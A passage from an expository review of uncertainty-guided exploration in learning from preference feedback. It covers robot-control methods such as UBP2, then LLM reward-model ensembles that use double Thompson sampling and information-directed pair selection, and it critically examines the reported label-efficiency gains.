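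and carries out only the first action before planning again. Here H is the number of steps it looks ahead (7 or 11 in the main tests), and γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. Each μ is the average prediction of an ensemble and each σ is its uncertainty, where *r* stands for reward, *d* for transitions and *q* for the value of whatever follows the last simulated step. The weights λ adjust automatically during training. Once the label budget runs out, the robot stops planning and uses an ordinary learned policy.

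Unlike RUNE's bonus, the term λ_d σᵈ can send the robot back to a door whose behaviour it cannot yet predict. However, the method measures transition uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, which Nabail and colleagues say combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Only the reward term uses a measure designed to separate the two, so UBP2 could still direct the robot towards a noisy television.

Their theorem does allow random transitions, modeled as Gaussian noise added to each next state. It replaces the neural ensembles with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose epistemic uncertainty has an exact formula. It also assumes that the reward model's error bars are reliable, without deriving this from the number of comparisons. For the Matérn kernels used in PROSTO's analysis, the regret bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes only if the smoothness ν exceeds the number of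 dimensions in the state and action combined. Robot arms usually have too many dimensions to meet this condition.

In experiments on ten Meta-World tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 labels, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1%. MRN reached 61.6% and RUNE 60.8%. These figures average over the whole of training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final policy. Removing parts of the method gives a better idea of what helped:

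| Version of UBP2 | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1 |
| No reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5 |
| No value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| No transition uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Different choice of clips for the rater | 69.3 |
| None of the four features | 62.6 |

Uncertainty about transitions mattered much more for planning than uncertainty about rewards. The reward ensemble was still useful, because even the version in the second row used the ensemble's disagreement to choose clips. These comparisons used only five runs per task, and standard errors on some tasks exceeded 20 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

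The rule for choosing clips adds the average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of that probability. A pair with an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 1.00, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.90. The rule can therefore give higher scores to lopsided comparisons, from which the learner should learn little. It still worked better than selection by disagreement alone on the harder tasks tested.

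UBP2 was less successful when the robot had to learn from images. It matched the same method without uncertainty bonuses on a walking task, and did worse than methods without a transition model on a running task.

None of these experiments tests exploration under random transitions. Meta-World and the walking tasks run on a physics simulator that computes the next state deterministically from the current state and action, and none of the four papers reports adding noise to the transitions. Each episode may begin differently, so these tasks are close to deterministic contextual MDPs. In such an environment, disagreement about transitions is entirely epistemic, which makes it a safer guide to exploration than it would be if transitions were random.

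SENIOR succeeded in 84% of 80 trials on a physical robot arm, compared with 58% for MRN with RUNE. But Ni and colleagues trained the policies in simulation first, so the physical arm did no exploring.

### Choosing which responses to compare

When a language model answers a single prompt, the main unknown is what the rater wants. To represent this uncertainty, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used an *epistemic neural network* in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. Such a network has an extra input, *z*, that selects one of many plausible reward functions. In their version, *z* picks one of ten small networks attached to a fixed language model, Gemini Nano. For each prompt, the language model generated 100 responses, and the learner chose two to show a simulated rater.

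They compared four ways of choosing a pair of responses. Passive exploration takes two different responses at random. Boltzmann exploration favours responses that a single reward model scores highly. Infomax picks the pair for which the ensemble's predicted preferences vary most. Double Thompson sampling draws two members of the ensemble and takes the response that each scores highest, drawing again if the two responses are the same.

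Double Thompson sampling learned fastest. It needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods that did not use uncertainty estimates. Infomax started well but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels to find out which of two poor responses was worse.

The results hold with a fairly noisy rater. When the simulated rater judged the same pair twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time, which is roughly what would be expected from someone who picks the better response 74% of the time. In one example, the rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time, but both methods at times predicted the opposite. Double Thompson sampling corrected its mistake because the ensemble was still uncertain. Boltzmann exploration did not correct its mistake.

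This experiment changed only the reward model, not the language model. The final system wrote 100 responses and returned the one with the highest score, so exploration could help it select good responses but not produce new ones.

### A language model that learns as it explores

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed that limitation. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering subjects such as writing, coding and science. The simulated rater was a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

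Their best algorithm, *information-directed exploration*, handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, each of the 100 members of an ensemble predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first response.
3. The algorithm shows the rater the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions:

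$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_{z}\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(y)-r_z(y')\big)\Big]$$

4. It updates the reward model and then the language model before moving on to the next 64 prompts.

Each member of the ensemble combines a fixed random network with a trainable one. The trainable network learns to compensate for the random one where there are comparisons. Elsewhere, the members' scores differ because their random networks differ. All members share the same underlying language model, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters but cannot represent uncertainty about what that model has learned.

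The algorithm avoids most lopsided comparisons because it measures the variance of probabilities instead of rewards. If half the members predict a reward difference of 7 and half predict 9, their probabilities are all above 99.9% and the variance is almost zero. If half predict −1 and half predict 1, the variance is 0.05. The predictions differ by 2 in both cases, but the members disagree about which response is better only in the second.

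One prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would reveal nothing about what the rater wants. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

This is essentially infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. It probably succeeds here partly because the language model improves throughout training, so the 16 candidates get better and the algorithm has fewer poor responses to waste labels on. But Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with double Thompson sampling, so this explanation is untested.

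### Online updating and exploration

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched an offline method that used 200,000. The two methods differ in more than exploration, however. Asghari and colleagues tested two others in between:

| Method | Source of the responses | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
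| Online | Model updated after every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Model updated after every 64 labels | The pair out of 16 with the greatest variance |

The difference between the offline and online methods comes mainly from frequent updating, which gives the rater fresh responses from a better model. It also depends on a small change to the training rule. The original rule strengthens each response in a pair according to its predicted chance of winning, minus one half. Online training with this rule eventually collapsed, and adding a small positive constant, called an *affirmative nudge*, prevented this.

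Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of deliberate exploration more closely, because both methods generate responses in the same way and update equally often. Their reward networks differ slightly, but the more complex kind did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and exploration each gave large gains, but the tenfold saving is for both together, and they give no separate factor for exploration.

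They also project that a million labels would achieve what an offline method needs a billion to do, a gain of 1,000 times. This comes from fitting the following curve to each method's win rate *w* after *n* labels and extending it:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The fitted numbers *a* and *b* differ between methods. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels was measured, but the thousandfold gain at a million labels is a guess about a scale that nobody tested. It compares a million labels with a billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 training prompts available, so the projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Together, the two gains imply that the offline requirement grows roughly like *n* to the power 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

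### What the reward model added

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their online method. They don't identify the algorithms they tried or say whether any used an exploration bonus like XPO's, so the result is evidence only against the versions they tried.

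A reward model might help because it can rank unlabelled responses, which a method that trains only on labelled pairs cannot use. For every 64 labels, the online algorithm trains the language model on 512 ordered pairs of responses, of which only 128 come from pairs that the rater judged. The other 384 come from the reward model's rankings of unlabelled responses, including responses to 64 prompts that the rater did not see in that round. Keeping a reward model also makes it easy to add an ensemble and measure disagreement before asking for a label.

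The experiment may have favoured reward models, because the simulated rater was a reward model built on a related language model. The same rater supplied both the training labels and the final win rates, so the tenfold saving applies to learning that rater's preferences. The saving could be smaller with real people, who disagree with one another and may change their minds.

All training used single responses, so there were no random transitions to learn. Asghari and colleagues list conversations and agents as future work and suggest adding a model that predicts later rewards. They also suggest representing uncertainty about the language model as well as the reward model. In a conversation, the ensemble would have to distinguish a reply whose value is unknown from one whose value depends on what an unpredictable user says next.
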